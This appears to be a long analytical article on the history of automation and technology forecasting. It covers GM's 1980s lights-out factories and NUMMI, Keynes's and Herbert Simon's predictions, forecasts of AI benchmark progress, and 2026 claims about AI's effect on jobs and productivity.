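Managers wanted lights-out factories because a machine costs the same to own whether it runs eight hours a day or twenty-four. A night shift without workers spreads that cost over more output and adds almost nothing to the wage bill.

In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah write that the project was supposed to use 4,000 robots and cut up to two years from GM's five-year production cycle. The plant GM built there, called Vanguard, was a small axle factory with just over 50 robots, 12 assembly cells, driverless carts and an automatic warehouse. GM planned to employ 42 hourly workers on two shifts and nobody on the third. *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas class project that summarises press reports, lists the equipment's cost as $52 million, or about $1.2 million per hourly worker.

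Vanguard started making axles in the autumn of 1986 as a test. In 1987 it switched from one axle design to another in under ten minutes, which was an achievement, and in 1988 it began supplying axles for cars GM sold. GM closed the plant in August 1992. Weber reports that it never reached the lights-out goal, though GM moved some of its techniques to other plants.

A production line that works well with a few people around may produce much less without them. Suppose a line jams once every four hours on average (an invented figure). If workers clear each jam in ten minutes, the line runs about 96 percent of the time. If nobody is there, the first jam stops the line until morning, and it runs for an average of about three and a half hours of an eight-hour night. To average seven hours, it could jam only about once every 30 hours, so it would need to be more than seven times as reliable.

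### Detroit-Hamtramck

GM tried automation on a much larger scale at its Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant. The plant cost $500 million and opened in 1985 with 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that carry parts or car bodies around a factory.

According to *Results*, from the same University of Texas class project, robots smashed cars, dismembered each other, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere. The guided vehicles kept breaking down. The computers monitoring the line produced more data than the workers had time to read, so nobody adjusted the robots soon enough. After a year the plant was still running at half its capacity.

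The most colourful of these stories come from a single 1991 press article, so some may be exaggerated. But reporting from 1986 supports the general picture. The Monitor found that GM's two newest plants in and around Detroit employed more people and were less productive than many of the older factories run by GM's American rivals. "The software has been a problem," Smith admitted.

Software mattered so much because GM was joining hundreds of machines into one system. If a line needed all 260 robots at the same moment and each worked 99 percent of the time, the line would run only 7 percent of the time (0.99 to the 260th power). At 99.9 percent each, it would run 77 percent of the time. Real factories limit these stoppages by keeping half-finished cars between sections, but that takes space and money. The machines also had to exchange data, and each supplier used its own format. GM proposed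 a common standard, the Manufacturing Automation Protocol, but it progressed much more slowly than planned.

GM soon scaled back its plans. It had intended to build its next family cars on guided vehicles that would carry each body between independent workstations, so that one faulty car would not hold up the rest. By late 1986 it had gone back to an ordinary assembly line. It also cut the planned starting output of Saturn, its new small-car company, from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000.

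GM's share of the American car market fell from 48 to 36 percent under Smith. It is hard to say how much automation contributed to that, since buyers may simply have preferred other companies' cars. Phil Benton, a former president of Ford, said he would not count automation among the industry's major problems in the 1980s.

Robert Lutz, an executive who worked at GM, Ford and Chrysler, said that GM had replaced line workers with technicians, who cost more, and had taken on huge capital costs. GM's accounting system recorded the removal of the line workers as a saving. Research by Marvin Lieberman and Rajeev Dhawan, cited in the Tuck case, found that productivity in GM's plants declined between 1984 and 1991, when the new equipment should have paid off.

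### NUMMI

In those years GM's most productive American plant was one of its least automated. That plant was New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), which GM and Toyota set up in 1983 in an old GM factory in Fremont, California. Under GM, the factory had poor morale and the highest assembly costs in the company. Toyota managed the new plant, and more than three-quarters of its workers had worked there under GM.

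Toyota sent many of the workers to Japan for training. It replaced many narrow job categories with two, put the workers in teams and let them stop the line when they saw a fault. The first car, a Chevrolet Nova based on the Toyota Corolla, came off the line in December 1984.

John Krafcik, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared NUMMI with GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee and Toyota 57.7, but these figures overstate the gap in efficiency, because GM made far more of its own parts and so its employees did much more of the work on each car. According to *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 2012), the MIT researchers therefore counted hours only for tasks that nearly every assembly plant does, and adjusted for the size of the car and its optional equipment.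 They measured quality by surveying owners after three months and counting only faults that the assembly plant could have prevented.

| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Defects per 100 cars | about 130 | 45 | 45 |
| Average stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

When the comparison covers the same work, the fivefold gap in cars per employee shrinks to a twofold gap in hours, which is still very large. NUMMI closed most of it with American workers and a conventional assembly line. Kaizen Institute's *GM Toyota a contrast* (2016) reports the MIT researchers' impression that GM's extra hours went to people who moved parts or did other indirect work. These workers filled the aisles at Framingham, whereas at Takaoka the aisles were nearly empty and almost every worker in sight was adding something to a car.

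Management may not explain all of NUMMI's lead. Toyota designed the car, and a well-designed car takes less time to assemble. MacDuffie and Pil write that they could not adjust for this because they had no good measure of it for final assembly. Framingham was also only one plant, and it was old.

The wider study answers part of this objection. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, analysed 62 plants around the world. They found that plants with small stocks and skilled, flexible workers (what they called lean production) needed far fewer hours and had fewer defects, even after allowing for scale, the mix of models and the age of the design. They also argued that new technology pays off more in such plants. A survey at one point in time can't rule out that good managers do everything better, including lean production.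 By 1993 the gap between Japanese-run plants in North America and those of GM, Ford and Chrysler had narrowed, with averages of 18.2 and 20 hours per car.

NUMMI did use robots. IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* describes one that the workers called Christine, which was about to take over one of the most backbreaking jobs in the plant. NUMMI's agreement with the union promised that robots would not eliminate any jobs, so workers had little reason to resist them.

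Teams and trust alone were not enough, either. At Volvo's Uddevalla factory in Sweden, small teams built complete cars, and each worker's task took 1.5 to 3.5 hours instead of about a minute. The factory needed about twice as many hours per car as NUMMI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*.

### Flexible machines in two countries

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School found a similar contrast in metal-cutting factories. In 1986 he compared 35 American flexible manufacturing systems with 60 Japanese ones. These systems are groups of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that can switch from one part to another without a long stop.

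*Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* (Adler, 1991) reports Jaikumar's comparison of American and Japanese manufacturing systems. An American system typically made 10 different parts and a Japanese one 93. American firms took two and a half to three years and 25,000 hours of work to get a system running, while Japanese firms took 15 to 21 months and 6,000 hours. Jaikumar also counted 18 Japanese systems that ran untended for part of the time and no American ones, so Japanese firms had some lights-out production by 1986 with much the same kind of machinery.

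Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, casts doubt on the first of these findings. His database covered 799 systems in 26 countries, and the average system made between 172 and 182 product variants in each of the main countries. American firms may have been catching up, since more than 60 percent of their systems in the database dated from after 1982, or Jaikumar and Tchijov may have counted variants differently. Tchijov's other figures fit Jaikumar's better. American systems cost $11.7 million on average, against $7.8 million in Japan, partly because American aerospace companies bought unusually precise equipment. Japanese firms cut their staff by a factor of 6 and American firms by 4.7.

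Tchijov noticed that American companies usually bought complete systems from a supplier, while many Japanese and European companies developed some of the equipment and software themselves. According to MacDuffie and Krafcik, the supplier's specialists in a traditional mass-production plant get a new machine working and then leave, taking what they learned to the next customer. In a lean plant, the workers who will run the machine often do this job, so they can keep improving it for years. Japanese plants called this "giving wisdom to the machine".

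American companies were badly placed to copy them. Adler cites an estimate that fewer than 200 American firms spent more than 2 percent of payroll on formal training, while leading foreign firms spent up to 6 percent. Much of the gap was in basic skills such as simple statistics and problem-solving.

The National Academies cautioned that flexible systems would help a manufacturer of small, changing batches more than a mass producer of standard parts. A factory that makes one axle design for months gains little from a ten-minute changeover, so Vanguard's best result was probably worth less to GM than it would have been to a smaller company.

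Jaikumar thought changes of this kind were slow in any country. His history of the Italian gunmaker Beretta, published in Ranta (1989), *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing*, describes six new manufacturing systems that the firm had adopted since the Napoleonic period. Each took about ten years to absorb and required changes to the firm's machines, jobs and organisation. GM wanted to transform dozens of plants within a decade while also introducing new models and reorganising its divisions.

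*An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* (1987) was more optimistic. It surveyed 253 plants, found rapid exponential growth and suggested that factory-of-the-future concepts would become widespread "soon". The forecast gave no date and, like the robot forecasts, extrapolated from a small base.

### What runs unattended now

Lights-out production did eventually work in some factories. Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, has production lines that can run unsupervised for several weeks, according to The Economic Realms' *How robots and people team up to manufacture things in new ways* (2013). Laser cutting, injection moulding and 3D printing can also run unattended overnight. In these processes the machine holds a rigid part or a raw material in a known position and repeats the same motions. In modern chip factories, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between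 machines, and people mostly monitor and maintain the equipment.

Car assembly is much harder to automate. Workers have to push wiring, carpets, seals and trim into a body that is never quite identical to the last one, and soft parts change shape when a machine grips them.

Tesla made a mistake similar to GM's in the old NUMMI building, which it bought in 2010, but corrected it within months instead of years. It planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week there on a highly automated line by the end of 2017, but it built only 2,425 in that year's entire last quarter. In April 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". The company scrapped a complex network of conveyors, put people back on some tasks and added an assembly line in a large tent. It reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June 2018, six months late.

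Chinese companies have since opened what they call dark factories. Xiaomi, an electronics maker, says its Beijing phone factory, which opened in 2024, runs around the clock, can make about 10 million phones a year and has automated all its key processes. People may still do other work there, and companies have an interest in making a plant sound emptier than it is. But the claim is plausible because phones are small, rigid and nearly identical. China as a whole is far from lights-out production. In 2024 it had roughly 100 million manufacturing workers and about 2 million factory robots, or fifty workers per robot.

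Even the most automated plants need people to design the process, change it for new products, bring in materials and repair what breaks. Those people may work in another building or on another shift, so a factory can run with its lights off and still have staff.

### Factory Zero in 2026

GM now calls the Detroit-Hamtramck plant Factory Zero and builds electric trucks there. In June 2026, Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* reported that the company had installed about 50 Fanuc robot arms to help attach parts during assembly. GM had temporarily laid off 1,300 workers in March and had not called any back. It had permanently laid off another 1,200 the previous October.

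James Cotton, president of the local branch of the United Auto Workers, said the company could have brought some of those workers back instead of installing robots. GM replied that the cuts had nothing to do with the robots and came solely from poor sales of electric vehicles, according to Audacy's *GM replaces workers with robots*. The company described the arms as cobots, robots that work beside people, and said they would improve safety and ergonomics.

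The evidence mostly supports GM's explanation for the layoffs. *General Motors extends idle period at Detroit EV plant* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reported that GM had stopped production because of weak demand for electric vehicles and was planning to make more heavy-duty trucks in Flint. Also, if each of the 50 robots did the work of three people, about the national ratio that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated, they would replace only 150 workers, or 12 percent of the 1,300.

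Cotton's complaint, though, was about which workers would return, and the robots could affect that. If electric truck sales recover, GM may need up to 150 fewer people than before to build the same number of trucks. Workers with little seniority would probably not be called back, and their jobs would appear in official figures as lost to the slump.

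## Forecasts that proved right or too cautious

Technocracy, the Triple Revolution memorandum and the robot forecasts for 1990 are famous partly because they failed, so they are a poor sample of past forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 100 such forecasts and 40 came true, and that writers still discuss half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. Readers would see 30 failures and 4 successes and conclude that 88 percent of the forecasts failed, when 60 percent did. A fairer record needs some forecasts that did well, and some studies in which a researcher scored every forecast on a list.

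### Keynes on living standards

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He was writing during a slump, when, by his account, people were saying that the era of rapid growth was over.

Keynes based his argument on compound interest, assuming that capital would grow 2 percent a year and technical efficiency a little over 1 percent. Hagemann (2026), in *Keynes und die ökonomischen Möglichkeiten für unsere Enkelkinder aus heutiger Sicht*, redoes the calculation with modern growth theory. If the population stays constant, output grows by the gain in efficiency plus the growth of capital multiplied by capital's share of income, which is a little over a third. That gives growth of 1 + 0.35 × 2 = 1.7 percent a year, which would make output 5.4 times as large after a century.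 Keynes's full range, a four- to eightfold rise, needs growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 percent a year.

Americans had 7.2 times as much disposable income per head in 2024 as in 1930, after adjusting for prices, according to *Real Disposable Personal Income* (2025), a table from the US data service FRED. The multiple is 6.7 if measured from 1929, before the slump. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British output per person in 2011 was already just over five times its 1931 level. *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, from the think tank Avenir Suisse, puts Swiss income at about six times its 1930 level. All three countries reached Keynes's forecast range years before his deadline.

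Keynes made his forecast conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the United States now has almost three times as many people as in 1930. Growth still matched his forecast, so he was right about the rate but wrong that it depended on those conditions.

Keynes also did not say whose standard of living he meant. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, points out that the median American family's income grew much more slowly than output per head. At its 1947 to 2012 growth rate, that income would multiply by just over three and a half in a century, slightly below the range Keynes predicted. The economist Robert Solow, whom Hagemann quotes, called Keynes's "utter lack of interest in distributional matters" a serious flaw.

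### The fifteen-hour week

In the same essay, Keynes forecast that people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, which people quote against him. He was less firm about this than about incomes, writing only that such a week "may put off the problem" of how to live without work "for a great while". Still, the forecast does not fit the present on any reasonable reading.

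Fifteen hours a week is 780 hours a year. The figures below are OECD data from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table by the Japanese research institute JILPT. They include part-time workers, so some of the fall reflects the growth of part-time jobs. The OECD compiles them to show trends within a country, and small differences between countries mean little.

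| Country | Hours in 1985 | Hours in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,796 | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,512 | −6% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,331 | −20% |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,617 | −23% |

If hours kept falling at the pace since 1985, Germany would reach 780 in about 2117. The United States would need roughly seven centuries.

Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week also went well beyond the trend of his own time. Friedman puts the full-time American working week at 69 hours in 1830 and 47 in 1930. He thinks the forecast was roughly consistent with that decline, but another fall of the same proportion would have cut the week only to 32 hours. The actual week was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980.

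The two forecasts, a 15-hour week and incomes four to eight times higher, could hardly have come true together. If the work week fell from 47 hours to 15 and the same share of people worked, output per hour would have to reach 12.5 times its starting level for incomes to rise fourfold, and 25 times for them to rise eightfold. That would take productivity growth of 2.6 or 3.3 percent a year, respectively, for a century. American productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since 1947, which would multiply it by about 8.8 in a hundred years. At that pace, Americans who moved to a 15-hour week would have seen their incomes rise less than threefold.

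### Why people kept working

Higher hourly pay makes time off easier to afford, but it also raises the earnings lost for each hour off, so economic theory does not determine whether people will work more or less. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours* (2025), which summarises research on 1800 to 2025, reports that people worldwide took 35 to 40 percent of the rise in productivity as shorter hours and the rest as more output. Keynes correctly predicted that hours would fall, but his two figures imply that people would take more than 70 percent of the rise as free time, which was far too high.

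New products are part of the reason. A person in 1930 could not want a home computer or most of what a modern hospital does. Health spending rose from 3.5 percent of US output in 1930 to 18 percent in 2024, according to Hagemann. Keynes saw that the desire to outdo the neighbours might never be satisfied, but he gave new goods hardly any role.

Friedman blames inequality above all. The median American family's income grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and only 0.3 percent a year after that, and the working week stopped shrinking at about the same time. Families that were barely getting richer had little to spend on leisure. This explanation fits the timing better than the rival one that work became more pleasant as people left farms and dangerous factories, because that move was well under way long before the 1970s.

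The inequality argument is weaker outside the United States. Friedman himself says inequality widened in practically all rich countries, yet Crafts's figures show British men's average hours fell from 2,062 a year in 1981 to 1,840 in 2011. German hours kept falling too. Unequal growth probably helps explain why the American week stopped shrinking, but it cannot be the main reason why no rich country came near a fifteen-hour week. The WID.world researchers put more weight on trade unions and labour parties, which had won many of the earlier cuts in hours.

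Crafts thinks economists have missed much of the growth in free time because it came in retirement. In 1931 a British man of 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement, and in 2011 he could expect 16.4. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep rose from about 169,000 to 268,000, or 58 percent. Assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw, Crafts estimates that Keynes would have predicted a rise of 53 percent, slightly less than what happened.

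This only partly supports Keynes's forecast. Some of the extra hours went to housework and childcare, and leisure alone rose 42 percent, less than the 56 percent Keynes might have expected. The calculation covers only men, and Crafts had to guess how much housework they did in 1931. But long retirements also help explain long working weeks, since people have to save for them. A 65-year-old British man could expect to live 11 more years in 1931 and 18 more in 2011, so the later retiree needed about 1.6 times the savings for the same standard of living.

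Over the century Keynes was right that technological unemployment would pass, although a reader in 1933 would not have thought so.

### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, who had called the cybernation writers alarmists, was wrong about how soon machines would match people but broadly right about jobs. In a 1960 essay, *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?*, he expected machines to be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than twenty-five years. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that within twenty years they would be able to do any work a man could do. Both forecasts had run out by 1985, when computers could keep accounts and play respectable chess but could not hold a conversation or clear a table. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years,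 but it took forty.

Yet Simon expected full employment because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or make 2 repairs an hour, while a person can process 5 invoices or make 1 repair. The machine is faster at both, but each repair takes the machine as long as 50 invoices, and the person only as long as 5. As long as machine time is scarce, the machine should process invoices and the person should make repairs. Simon thought people would keep work that needed flexible movement in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

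American payrolls grew from about 61 million jobs in 1965 to 97 million in 1985. Unemployment was 7.2 percent in 1985, so the country was not at full employment, but machines had not removed the need for workers. This supports his conclusion more than his reasoning. He had argued that jobs would survive even if machines could do everything, and his argument went untested because no such machines arrived in those twenty years.

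Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the remaining work pays enough to live on. Leontief's horses lost their jobs because their feed cost more than their work was worth. If a machine can do a repair in half an hour and machine time costs $40 an hour, no firm will pay a person more than $20 for that repair. If machine time falls to $4 an hour, the most a person can earn from it is $2.

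### Forecasts of AI since 2022

Simon's forecast of machine ability was decades too early, but recent forecasters have more often expected advances later than they came. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued over long-term risks and tried to improve one another's forecasts. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

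Four of the questions were about tests of AI. Three asked what the best system would score by mid-2024 on MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

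| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference work, reports the same averages. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

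Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four results, so these are not four independent forecasting failures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters tend to start from how slowly things usually change, which works well on most subjects but greatly hurt their accuracy on AI.

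Forecasts made after 2022 were also too cautious. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems, many of them research-level, from the research group Epoch AI.

| Date | Best or record score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | Best model at launch |
| October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro |
| March 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra |

Epoch AI revised the problem set before the last result, so the first and last scores are not for exactly the same problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the final score to 98 percent.

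In a May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a small prediction market, traders gave a 4 percent chance to a score of 90 percent or more by the end of the year and thought a score of 60 to 80 percent most likely. A score of at least 90 percent came about four months later. A straight line through the October and March scores would have reached about 83 percent by December, so the traders were more cautious than a linear extrapolation.

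OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which is a reason to doubt its models' scores. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI could not see and 25 percent of those it could. The gap was not statistically significant, and cheating would produce the opposite result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, with OpenAI never having seen five of the eight problems the model solved at least once.

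### Scoring whole lists

People remember the AI forecasts that models exceeded, so these cases also have a selection problem. Studies of long lists of forecasts partly correct for this. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) took 100 innovations that a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000. His reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The 80 percent success rate for forecasts on computers and communication comes from this study.

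The grading was fairly loose, and Open Philanthropy found that the eight reviewers often rated the same forecast very differently. A former colleague of Albright's who writes the blog Andy Hinesight graded the list again, strictly, and got similar results, which is some reassurance about the total. Open Philanthropy also argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent of their list to come true. If so, a score below half means they were far too confident as well as often wrong.

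In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay writes that anyone in 1966 who had extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than occurred, and that electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little.

Accuracy varies widely across other lists of forecasts. George Wise sorted old forecasts into 18 fields in 1976, and O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that 18 percent were right in housing and 78 percent in the best field. There were only 22 housing forecasts, though, so four were right, and a fifth would have raised the share to 23 percent. Individual forecasters can do much worse. Luu's *Futurist predictions* rates 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's forecasts as right.

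Carie Mullins has run some of the largest checks of past forecasts. She led a 2012 study for the US defence department, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports her finding that a forecast's method and time horizon mattered more than most of its other features. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), she set out to verify at least 400 forecasts, four times as many as Albright had.

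Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to date an event too late as too early, but this result is uncertain because nobody can measure how late an event is until it occurs. The researchers also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

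Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* scored forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. The forecasts were fairly accurate overall, and significantly better for technologies that gather and process information than for those that mainly have physical effects.

All these lists leave out forecasts too vague to grade, which may well have been the worst. The lists also mostly cover inventions and include little about jobs.

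### What machines can do and what people do with them

Forecasters have not been reliably better at predicting machines than economies. Simon's forecast of machine capability was more than forty years too early, while the tournament's superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold ten years later than it came. Keynes correctly forecast average income in rich countries a century ahead, because it had a fairly steady trend, but he was wrong about what people would do with the money.

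Choices of this kind are hard to predict from a machine's abilities. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible when Kay wrote, and he said they were absent because "we don't want them". Demand can also exceed expectations. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, cites mobile phones, whose success surprised even some of their promoters. In the early 1980s the consultants McKinsey told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 American subscribers by 2000; the actual number was more than 100 million. The phones worked as the engineers had expected, but the consultants had underestimated how cheap they would become and how many people would want one.

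A forecaster who was too cautious about AI in 2022 has learned a lot about how quickly AI capabilities can improve, but much less about the later steps, such as productivity growth. Tier 4 scores rose from about 5 percent to nearly 98 percent in fourteen months. US output per hour grew 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with a long-run average of 2.2 percent. That year covers most of the period in which the scores rose.

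Capability still affects when economic change can begin. If machines can do a task ten years sooner than expected, firms can start redesigning work around them ten years sooner, even if the redesign takes as long as usual. The 1966 commission estimated that an innovation needed about five years after its first commercial use to have a large effect on the economy. By that estimate, an AI system first sold in 2026 would have its main effect on productivity around 2031.

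## What is claimed and measured about the AI transition in 2026

Forecasters disagree about whether AI's rising test scores will be followed by economic gains within a few years, over decades or hardly at all. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) observe in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by orders of magnitude, and that forecasts of its effect on jobs range from negligible to catastrophic.

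Several of the boldest forecasts come from people who sell AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Elon Musk's companies develop both AI models and humanoid robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied explosive growth, roughly ten times faster than today's, at the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI also built the GATE model.

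Those who expect slower change include Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor (both Princeton computer scientists), the economist Daron Acemoglu, and most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, holds views closer to theirs than to his chief executive's.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs go; unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | None, but worded as "could" |
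| Amodei | June 2026 | "Significant enduring job loss" | No date | A "decent possibility" |
| Altman | June 2025 | "Whole classes of jobs" disappear while wealth grows quickly | 2030s for abundance, no date for jobs | None |
| Musk | November 2025 | Work becomes optional | 2035 to 2045 | AI and robots keep improving |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | AI beats the best human coders, then people at everything | 2027 | One scenario among several |
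| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2024 | Explosive growth, about 50% likely | 2100 | AI can replace human labour broadly |
| GATE | March 2025 | A path for world output | The user chooses | The user's assumptions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | The economy changes slowly | "Decades" | None |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | AI adds about 0.07 points a year to productivity growth | 2034 | AI improves only modestly |
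| Surveyed economists | March 2026 | US output grows 2.5% a year | 2030 | None |
| McCrory | July 2026 | AI does not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | Other causes do not count |

### Amodei's revisions

Amodei's first forecast is one of the few with a number and a date. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The one-year mark has passed, and US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. For it to reach 10 percent by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work. That is possible, but it would take a slump like the one that began in December 2007, when the rate went from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years.

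By January 2026, Amodei had changed the verb in his forecast. His essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), says AI will "disrupt" half of those jobs over one to five years. A worker can keep a disrupted job and do it differently, so this version could come true without any fall in employment. Donald Michael chose the same word in the 1960s for the same reason. In May, Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent might expand to fill the worker's day. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss but gave no unemployment figure or deadline. The press still attaches a deadline. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported in late November that the warning concerned "some" entry-level office jobs.

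Amodei's warnings also advertise what his product can do, and critics have accused him of hype. But he has asked governments to tax companies like his. His disagreement with McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is more informative than his motives. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". That qualification could explain away almost any rise in unemployment, but McCrory's own method offers a check, because a rise caused by AI should be largest in the jobs most exposed to it. McCrory has a stake too, since reassurance benefits a company facing public anger about jobs.

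### Promises of abundance

Altman's remark about "whole classes of jobs" going away, which Karger and colleagues quote, comes from his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. In it he predicts systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, but he doesn't name the classes of jobs or give a year for their loss. Earlier technologies have already eliminated jobs such as telephone operator and lift attendant, so the remark would be true of most important technologies.

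Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional in ten to twenty years. He did not say how to measure whether this had happened. Work is already optional for anyone with enough savings, so a fair test might be whether someone without savings could live decently without a job. He has also promised a "universal high income", a more generous form of guaranteed income, without giving an amount, payer or date. He has a financial interest in these claims, because Tesla's value depends partly on investors believing that its robots will do most work.

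*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI systems beat the best human programmers early in 2027 and far surpass people at everything by the end of that year. In late 2026 of the story, AI takes some jobs and creates others, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. That part is due now, and the payroll evidence partly supports it. Kokotajlo, a co-author, wrote in November 2025 that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and gave "around 2030" as his date. He and his co-authors work for a non-profit that warns about AI, so an alarming scenario brings them attention.

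The argument for explosive growth is that AI could remove a limit on ordinary growth. A firm that keeps buying machines eventually lacks people to run them, so each new machine adds less. If AI can do the workers' tasks too, the economy can reinvest its output in more machines and more AI, which produce still more output and speed up research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if such AI arrives, because regulation and physical limits could still prevent it.

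GATE is a computer model of this reasoning. In the model, spending on computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the added output pays for more computing power. Users set their own assumptions about each step, so readers can check those assumptions but can't score GATE itself as a forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in explosive growth being possible.

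### The case for slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades because they think AI will spread slowly through the economy, however fast laboratories improve their models. They point to electricity, which factories took about forty years to use fully because they had to redesign their buildings and work around it. Their forecast has only a loose deadline, but it would be wrong if US productivity growth doubled for several years before 2035. Their reputations rest on the argument, and they renamed their newsletter after it.

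Acemoglu's estimate, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, is the most precise on the sceptical side. It concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and equipment cannot explain. He multiplied four numbers:

- the share of tasks that AI can affect, 19.9 percent;
- the share of those that firms can profitably hand to AI within ten years, 23 percent;
- the average saving in labour cost on such a task, 27 percent;
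- labour's share of the cost, 57 percent.

The result is about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses the same first and last numbers but gets 20 percent. The 28-fold difference arises because Acemoglu also multiplies by the 23 percent, which the other calculation leaves out, and uses a 27 percent gain per task instead of 175.1 percent.

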